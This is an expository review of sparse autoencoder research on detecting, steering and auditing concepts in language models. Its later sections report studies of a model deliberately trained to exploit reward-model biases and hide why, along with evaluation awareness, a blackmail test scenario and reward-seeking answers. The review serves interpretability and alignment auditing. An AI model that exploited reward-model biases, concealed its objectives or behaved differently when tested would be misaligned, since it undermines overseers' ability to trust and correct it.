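Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, a sentence about a brilliant scientist who celebrates remarkable findings is labeled active, present, positive and science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007.

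The first experiment correlated "science" with "positive" by increasing the share of positive sentences among the science sentences, at settings from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a detector that had confused the two concepts would make errors on them. A second experiment correlated the past tense with the passive voice.

The activations came from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of dictionary on them:

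- ReLU SAEs.
- TopK SAEs with 128 active latents.
- SpADE, whose latents respond according to their distance from the activation.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which reconstruct the difference between the activations of two sentences.

They compared these with public SAEs trained on ordinary text, an untrained SAE, the models' own neurons, and a linear probe for each of the 11 concept values. Their ReLU SAEs were not very sparse. About half of the latents were active on a typical input, so the results for this design may not apply to SAEs in normal use.

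### Scoring latents against labels

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) in this study compares latents' values with labels, whereas the MCC in *SynthSAEBench* compares directions. For each concept value $c_j$, the researchers find the latent $i(j)$ with the strongest correlation on the training sentences, then measure that correlation on the test sentences:

$$\text{MCC} = \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\;\text{corr}\big(z_{i(j)},\, c_j\big)$$

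The MCC averages correlations over the values of each concept, then over concepts. For example, if the best latents for positive, neutral and negative sentiment have correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, sentiment scores 0.6. If the other three concepts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the MCC is 0.7.

Two other scores start from a table of importances $R_{ij}$, which record how much a classifier relies on latent $i$ to predict concept $j$. Disentanglement asks whether a latent is important for only one concept. Let $P_{ij}$ be latent $i$'s importance for concept $j$ as a share of its total importance. Then

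$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. With four concepts, a latent that matters only for sentiment scores 1, one with 90% of its importance for sentiment and 10% for domain scores 0.77, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0.

Completeness applies the same formula to a concept's importance across latents, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm. A concept that depends on a single latent scores 1. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, a concept that depends equally on ten scores 0.75, and one that depends equally on 1,000 scores 0.25.

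Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC approaches 1 even for a representation that mixes every concept, if the concepts are strongly correlated in the test data. Random values can also score well if there are many of them relative to the number of examples, because some will match a concept by chance. Mueller and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing latents on the large training set and scoring them on test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

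### Detection under correlation

Probes had the highest MCC at correlations up to about 0.9, although their scores began to fall above 0.5. In the experiment with tense and voice, their scores dropped sharply from 0.9 onward. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were usually the best of the dictionaries, but TopK SAEs did relatively badly on positive sentiment. The public SAEs did about as well as the best dictionaries trained on the generated sentences, except on the past tense, where they did much better. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which concepts to look for, unless those concepts almost always occur together in the training data.

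In every kind of SAE, most latents were useful for predicting only one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept depended on many latents (low completeness). The performance of a $k$-sparse probe generally leveled off at about ten latents, though with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50. A single latent was not enough even for these simple concepts in sentences from a small grammar.

Which way of ranking latents worked better for a sparse probe also depended on the probe's size. On Pythia-70M, the L1 ranking was better for small probes, but the difference in means generally overtook it between five and ten units. Gurnee and colleagues had found the reverse order on neurons, which is another reason not to treat either ranking as generally superior.

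### Stability at complete correlation

The MCC of SSAEs stayed about the same up to a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues write that the theory behind SSAEs predicts this, but they acknowledge that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions.

The theory does not cover complete correlation. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. The difference between the two activations contains only the directions of the concepts that changed, and a sparsity limit favors explanations with few changes. Their theorem requires that, for every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes to each of the others. "Science" and "positive" can therefore be strongly correlated, but some pairs must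 change one without the other. If the two always change together, every difference contains either both directions or neither.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues' experiment with correlated concepts met this condition easily, because each pair differed in at most one concept. The SSAE had an MCC of 0.90 there, compared with 0.50–0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a linear probe. Mueller and colleagues instead paired training sentences at random, which doesn't make the condition easier to meet.

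Several features of the experiment could explain the stable score without contradicting the limit:

- The correlation may not have been complete. The description of the data states that sentiment remained uniform outside science, which would leave a third of the other sentences positive. If a quarter of all sentences were about science and all of those were positive, the ordinary correlation would be only 0.58.
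- Labels can agree perfectly while the concepts' strengths vary independently, which can reveal the separate directions.
- The other values of each concept still vary. If sentiment lies roughly along a line, the difference between negative and neutral sentences reveals the direction of positive sentiment too.
- The MCC may not detect a merger. On the uncorrelated test sentences, a latent equal to the sum of "science" and "positive" would have a correlation of 0.68 with the first and 0.74 with the second, and the metric allows both to use the same latent. If each had previously scored 0.9, the overall MCC would fall by only about 0.03.

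Mueller and colleagues also trained the SSAEs on the models' final layer and the other dictionaries on a middle layer. They report that the other designs did worse on the final layer in pilot experiments, but the difference in layers still makes it hard to attribute the SSAEs' stability to their design alone. The result is evidence that SSAEs tolerate strong correlation, but it doesn't show that they can separate concepts that always occur together.

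### Steering one latent at a time

High disentanglement suggests that steering a latent should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the latent most correlated with each concept value to five times its maximum value on the training data. As in the SCR test, they added back the SAE's reconstruction error before running the rest of the model. They then used probes on the final layer, trained on uncorrelated sentences, to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

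Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ from steering the latent for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}$$

where the sums leave out all values of the concept that $i$ belongs to. Selectivity is high if the latent for "science" has little effect on sentiment, tense and voice. Independence is high if the latents for those other concepts have little effect on "science". If steering raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and changes the other concepts' values by a total of 4, selectivity is 0.5. These were the average scores:

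| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

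Every average is below 1, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. The individual side effects were smaller than this may suggest. For "science", the denominator adds up seven other values, so a selectivity of 0.5 means that those values changed, on average, 29% as much as "science" did. The sum also counts a shift from active to passive twice, once for each value. Some latents did much better than average, with selectivity as high as 1.29 for one SSAE latent on Pythia.

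Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons in the table. Correlated training data therefore cannot be the main source of the side effects, which were already large when the concepts were almost independent. Complete correlation may still make them worse. Mueller and colleagues note that steering with SAEs trained at that setting tended to change several concepts in the generated text, but they give only a few examples.

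### Effects that add up

One possible explanation for the side effects is that latents interact, so that steering one changes what another does. Mueller and colleagues call two latents disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_i(\text{both}) = \Delta_i(\text{first}) + \Delta_i(\text{second})$$

The tests used steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the latents' maximum values. The sums explained 98–100% of the variance in the actual effects, even when the training correlation was 0.9.

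Features can be disjoint without being selective. For example, the latents for "science" and "positive" could have perpendicular decoder directions that each exactly match their concept, while later layers compute a "science" score mostly from the science direction but also, with a weight of 0.4, from the positive direction. If the "positive" score has the reverse weights, steering either latent changes both scores.

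| Latent steered | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Positive | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effects of steering the latents add up perfectly, even though each latent changes both concepts. Additivity only requires the later layers to respond roughly linearly to the changes, while changing one concept without the other also requires those layers to keep the two directions separate.

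Additivity does not imply that the latents operate in separate subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that they do. In a perfectly linear system, even two identical latents would pass the test. The finding still rules out interactions as the main cause of the side effects and makes the result of steering two latents together predictable.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

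The latent that best detects a concept may be the wrong one to steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent two scores, both based on the output tokens its decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt makes the model predict them.

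In Gemma 2 models, latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between tended to score low on both. One early latent fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a later latent with an input score of zero made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

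Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores improves steering by a factor of two to three. That factor compares their results on the AxBench steering benchmark with SAE scores published by other researchers. Choosing latents by their effects also improved on the paper's own unfiltered results, but by less. The best filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

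Choosing latents by their estimated effect does not make steering selective. When Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with the latents that had the largest estimated effect on the final-layer probes, the intended changes became larger, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower, because a latent with a large effect on one concept may also have large effects on others.

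Steering is also harder when a concept is spread over many latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most correlated with a behavior are not the best set for steering it, and that other latents similar to the probe direction can be about as effective. Crowding in the dictionary may also matter. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its neighbors' partly predicts how strongly the latent must be amplified to have a given effect. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in magnitude, so each latent still needs to be tested directly.

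### Suppressing concepts and removing latents

Work on suppression is more favorable to SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to make models fail to recognize one class, such as sports news, without affecting the other classes. Their score is the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the others.

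Their method reduces a latent more when its current value is more characteristic of the target. If a value is three times as likely on sports articles as on business articles, and these are the only two classes, the probability of sports is 0.75, so the method keeps a quarter of the value when sports is the target. On Gemma-2-2B with an SAE of about 65,000 latents, the method scored 0.60 for news topics and 0.51 for types of named entity. Applied to the model's neurons, it scored 0.35 and 0.08. Across four SAEs, two measures and five datasets, SAEs did better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers set the selected units to zero instead, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40.

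Fereidouni and colleagues also found that the separation between a representation's values for different classes predicted how selective suppression would be, with a correlation of 0.77. This seems to conflict with Mueller and colleagues' finding that good detection scores do not predict selective steering. But the correlation was across whole representations, including both SAEs and neurons, so it does not show that the score can identify selective latents within one SAE. The classes were also mostly alternatives, such as sports and business, rather than concepts that can occur together. Selectivity was measured by accuracy, which misses side effects too small to change an answer. Suppressing many latents moderately may also be more selective than setting a single latent to five times its maximum.

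In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied whether removing a latent has the same effect in different contexts. They removed one active latent from Gemma-2-2B's layer-12 activations in up to 64 contexts and compared how the scores of all output tokens changed. If the latent controlled one concept in a fixed way, these changes would all point in nearly the same direction.

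Among latents selected for their role in recalling a city's country, and active in enough contexts to test, very few showed a single consistent direction: 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka SAE. Between 14% and 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The method found no clear pattern for most of the rest.

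Latents can be important to a task without having a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues also selected latents that were active across tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt. Removing nine of them together from a TopK SAE lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing random sets of similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. Yet only three of the 239 latents selected across all tasks and SAEs had a single consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to favor a different token in each.

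These results are compatible with the nearly perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found. Mueller and colleagues tracked 11 concept values in simple sentences, while Hoang and colleagues tracked the whole vocabulary. Steering a latent could predictably raise the score for "science" even if the particular scientific words it favors depend on the sentence.

### What an intervention adds

Steering a latent and measuring several concepts at once reveals side effects that correlating the latent with labels does not. If we measured only one concept, a latent that raises both "science" and "positive" would look like a successful way to control either one.

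Steering a latent can have side effects even when the latent represents only one concept. In the example with perpendicular directions, both latents were correct and the later layers mixed their effects. Similarly, if a language model has learned that scientific writing tends to sound positive, steering even a perfect latent for "science" would make positive words more likely. If steering along a direction from a probe trained on sentences in which the two concepts are uncorrelated had the same side effects, the dictionary would be a less likely cause. Mueller and colleagues report steering results only for SAE latents.

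A null result is also hard to interpret, because if a concept has ten latents, removing one leaves the other nine. Amplifying a latent far beyond its normal range may produce an effect that the latent never has on ordinary text. Removing all the relevant latents together, and steering within the range of values that occurs naturally, would give better evidence of what the model normally uses.

Identifying what an intervention changed also requires labels. Mueller and colleagues could distinguish a change in "science" from a change in "positive" because their grammar also generated negative text about science and positive text about fantasy.

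## How concept audits miss or misattribute concepts

A concept audit inspects a model's activations to determine which concepts are present or used. An auditor might check whether a model represents that it is being tested, or whether it treats two groups of users differently. Unlike Mueller and colleagues, auditors usually have few labels, so they can mistakenly report errors in a probe or dictionary as findings.

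### Errors at each step

Most audits follow the same steps. The auditor chooses concepts, finds latents or trains probes for them, sets a threshold for each detector, counts how often it fires, and interprets the counts. Every step allows different errors:

| Step | Concept missed | Credit goes to a correlate | Concept reported when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose concepts | The list omits the concept that matters | The list has "doctor" but not "hospital", so "doctor" gets credit for both | The model lacks a listed concept, but some latent still seems to match |
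| Find latents or train probes | Child latents absorb some cases | The training examples never separate two concepts | One of many latents fits the labels by chance |
| Set thresholds | Weak activity falls below the threshold | Weak activity from a related concept exceeds the threshold | False alarms outnumber the real cases of a rare concept |
| Count activity | The sample of tokens skips the relevant ones | Longer texts have higher counts, so length looks like the concept | One stray firing marks a whole text |
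| Interpret | The auditor takes silence for absence | The auditor takes a predictor of a behavior for its cause | The auditor trusts a latent's description |

The threshold is especially important when a concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 texts contain a threat, and a probe detects 90% of threats with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 threats and about 100 other texts, so more than 90% of the texts it flags contain no threat.

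An audit that counts a text whenever any of its tokens activates a latent is biased toward long texts. If the latent activates by mistake on one token in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, the audit counts 18% of 200-token texts and 86% of 2,000-token texts. A group of users who write longer messages would then appear to mention the concept more often.

Auditors often find latents by their descriptions, which don't show how often a latent fails to fire on text that fits them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. Of the 1,347 latents with clear descriptions that they examined in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most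 a fifth. Bad texts don't fully explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Average sensitivity fell as width increased in seven SAE designs.

These figures probably understate the problem for audits. At this width, Tian and colleagues excluded the 79% of latents that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The new texts also resemble inputs that already activate the latent, so they would seldom include cases absorbed by the latent for a more specific concept. For example, a latent for "starts with S" could have perfect measured sensitivity and still miss "short". In early experiments, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions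 were sometimes too general. An auditor who relied on an overly general description would expect the latent to detect more than it does.

### Two groups with the same concept

Missed cases can distort an audit even more if they are concentrated in one of the groups it compares. Suppose an auditor compares 1,000 questions from each of two groups of users, and 250 questions in each group concern medicine. The dictionary has a latent for medical topics, but narrower latents for diabetes and pregnancy have absorbed it, so it doesn't fire on questions about either. Group A has 90 questions about diabetes and 60 about pregnancy, while group B has 30 and 20. The medical latent fires only on the remaining medical questions, 100 from group A and 200 from group B. The auditor would wrongly conclude that group B asks about medicine twice as often as group A, when both ask about it equally often.

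A larger sample would not help. The difference is already more than six standard errors, and more questions would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If a share $p$ of the questions contains the concept, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share it flags is

$$q = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The medical latent has no false alarms here, but its recall is 40% in group A and 80% in group B. Dividing both counts by the average recall of 60% would give 167 and 333, which still differ by a factor of two.

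A dense probe (a linear probe that can use the whole activation) avoids this error if its recall is the same in both groups. Another option is to pool latents and count a question if any of them fires.

| Detector | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical latent alone | 100 | 200 |
| Dense probe with 96% recall and 2% false alarms | 255 | 255 |
| Medical, diabetes and pregnancy latents | 250 | 250 |
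| Medical and diabetes latents | 190 | 230 |
| All three latents, if half of the questions that activate the narrow ones are not medical | 400 | 300 |

The dense probe slightly overstates both counts but shows no difference between the groups. It could still create a false difference if all its medical training examples were formal and one group wrote informally. Pooling is fully accurate only if the auditor finds every absorbing latent and those latents fire only on medical questions. In the last row, pooling reverses the direction of the original error.

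Real dictionaries may have both problems. The absorbing latents for first letters often fired on tokens without the relevant letter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that in TopK SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less, all the absorbing latents for a letter together accounted for only 50–71% of the tokens that its main latent missed, so even pooling all of them would have left many misses.

Absorption can also hide a real difference. If only 125 questions in group B concerned medicine and the latent again detected 80% of them, it would fire 100 times in each group.

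### Monitoring for known concepts

Monitoring is easier than most audits because the auditor knows which concept to look for and often has labels. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared ways to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews using a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE probe took each latent's maximum activation over the text, kept the 1,000 latents with the largest difference in means, and fitted a logistic regression to them. It generally did better than an ordinary probe on the last token, but did worse on film reviews when labels were scarce.

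The SAE probe's advantage depended on taking the maximum over all tokens. Doing the same with raw activations did not help, but Tillman and Mossing did not test a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of baseline reduced the SAE probe's advantage. A good score from 1,000 latents also does not show that any one of them tracks the concept. For harassment, ten latents were competitive when there was plenty of training data.

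The SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary probes in two of four comparisons on texts in other languages or a different format. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Latents that respond to a concept only in English, as the "living room" latent did, could cause such failures, but neither result establishes the cause.

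Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when extra computation is available. It adds a question after the text, such as whether the text contains violence, and then probes the last token. Prompted probing needed the fewest labels and generalized at least as well as the ordinary probe in all four comparisons. But the question prompts the model to evaluate the text for violence, so a positive result shows only that the model can recognize violence when asked. The model may not have represented violence while processing the original text. This limitation matters little for filtering harmful messages, but it could mislead an audit of what the model was already representing before the question.

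### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor looking for a hidden objective does not know in advance which concept matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with such an objective to test whether auditors could find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. It first trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting these biases, not just list its odd behaviors.

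Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent succeeded at this task 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier finding that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed if the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. The SAE may have helped partly by letting agents search for those documents.

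Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, whether or not the auditor could search the training data. It revealed latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no latent for reward-model bias in general.

This resembles absorption because specific latents fired and a general one did not, but the experiment does not establish the cause. The SAE may never have learned the general concept, which was probably rare in its training text. A dense probe for reward-model bias could test whether the model represented the concept on those recipes. If the model did, the auditor could check whether the chocolate latent's decoder direction had a component along the probe's direction.

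The auditing agents' assumptions also affected the result. Agents that could search only the early training text, which included the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they looked mainly at the later stages, where they expected the problem to have started.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

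Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in text instead of as a list of latents. One language model describes an activation, another tries to reconstruct it from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Agents with an NLA could identify a model's hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

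The comparison with SAEs was not entirely fair, because the NLA started as a copy of the audited model and its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but did not mention reward models. Agents with an NLA also did not find significantly more of the individual biases.

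NLA descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. These findings concern claims about the text, which researchers can check, but claims about a model's beliefs may be more or less reliable.

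Correlated concepts may explain why many invented details are close to the truth. If a chronicle and its dynasty usually occur together, naming the chronicle can help reconstruct an activation that represents only the dynasty. Deleting a false but related claim increased reconstruction error more than deleting an unrelated one, though the pattern was noisy. A merged latent causes a similar error when it adds a concept the activation does not contain.

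Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. Their method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, but only because those conversations were about designing evaluations. In a test where the model could commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the random sample missed the short passages in which the model mentioned it.

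Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot name it in advance as the answer to a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Detection and steering require the researcher to specify the concept first, and simpler methods often work better for these tasks. They point out that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activation, which puts an SAE probe at a disadvantage.

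Discovery starts without a chosen concept. A researcher might train an SAE on headlines, select the latents that predict how many readers click, and describe those latents to form hypotheses. In prior work, this procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

An unreliable latent can still help a researcher form a hypothesis. A latent for "surprise" might miss half of all surprising headlines and still suggest that surprise attracts readers. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the latent.

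This safeguard would correct the original error in the medical example. Labeling the questions would show 250 medical ones in each group, and the auditor would drop the claim of a difference. But if the true counts were 250 and 125 and the latent fired 100 times in each group, the auditor would see no difference, have no reason to label the questions, and miss the real difference between the groups.

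The hidden-objective audits have the same limitation. Auditors had to discover an unknown concept, but the SAE trained on generic text revealed only individual biases. SAEs may help auditors discover a concept when their dictionaries contain it, but an auditor cannot assume that they do.

Labeling does not separate correlated causes. If surprising headlines are usually short and readers respond only to length, surprising headlines would still get more clicks, however carefully they were labeled. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare headlines of the same length or change one property at a time.

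The monitoring results fit Peng, Movva and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts less well, because Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes often beat ordinary probes on known concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues allow for such exceptions. Their distinction is a reasonable guide to where SAEs have an advantage, but it doesn't determine whether a particular audit will succeed.

### Reading neurons directly

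In late 2026, several researchers proposed studying a model's own neurons instead of learned dictionaries. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of neurons in one Qwen model to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. These results do not address correlated concepts. A neuron that responds to both doctors and hospitals could count as having one coherent role, and random text rarely contains the examples needed to separate the two. Using neurons avoids errors introduced by training a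 dictionary, including absorption. But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, although they beat keyword searches and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Auditing all the relevant neurons may also be a large task, because larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

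### Checks for an auditor

To find cases that a latent misses, an auditor can run a dense probe on the same texts and examine those on which only the probe fires. If a narrower latent fires on most of them, absorption is a likely cause. If no related latent fires, the dictionary may lack the concept or the model may encode it weakly. Labeling a random sample then shows whether recall differs between groups. In the medical example, 200 labeled questions per group would include about 50 medical ones in each, and the latent would detect about 20 of them in group A and 40 in group B. This gap is more than four standard errors, so even a sample this small would reveal it.

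Trying several values of $k$ shows whether the auditor needs more than one latent for a concept. Across both groups, the medical latent alone has an F1 of 0.75. Adding the diabetes latent raises this to 0.91, and then adding the pregnancy latent raises it to 1. When dozens of latents each absorb a few cases, as with first letters, adding any one of them barely raises F1, so the auditor should also compare the sparse probe's F1 with that of a dense probe. If the dense probe's F1 is much higher, the selected latents are probably missing cases.

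Neither of these checks works if the labels conflate two concepts. To find out whether a detector responds to medicine or to formal language, the auditor needs informal medical questions and formal questions about other subjects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". NLA descriptions had also mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka". The researchers later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

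Training dictionaries with other seeds can show whether a finding depends on one training run. The auditor should repeat the whole comparison with each dictionary, because a matching latent may not give the same counts. Changing the width can expose a problem that appears with every seed. For example, every seed might produce a medical latent that misses diabetes and pregnancy because those topics have their own latents, but a narrower dictionary might lack those separate latents. If the narrower dictionary's medical latent fired on 250 questions in each group, the auditor would know that the original difference depended on the dictionary.

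Ablation tests whether the model uses a concept that a detector finds. The medical latent is already inactive on questions about diabetes, so ablating it there changes nothing. The auditor should also ablate the absorbing latents and, separately, the dense probe's direction before concluding that medical content has no effect.

Even when an intervention changes the output, the auditor still has to rule out a correlated concept as the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. They then edited NLA descriptions of the prompt to replace the reward with a penalty, and added the resulting change to the model's activation at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This is evidence that the edited direction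 affects the answer, but a random direction is a weak control. Adding a general penalty direction unrelated to even numbers would better test whether the effect depends on the model's representation of which numbers earn a reward.
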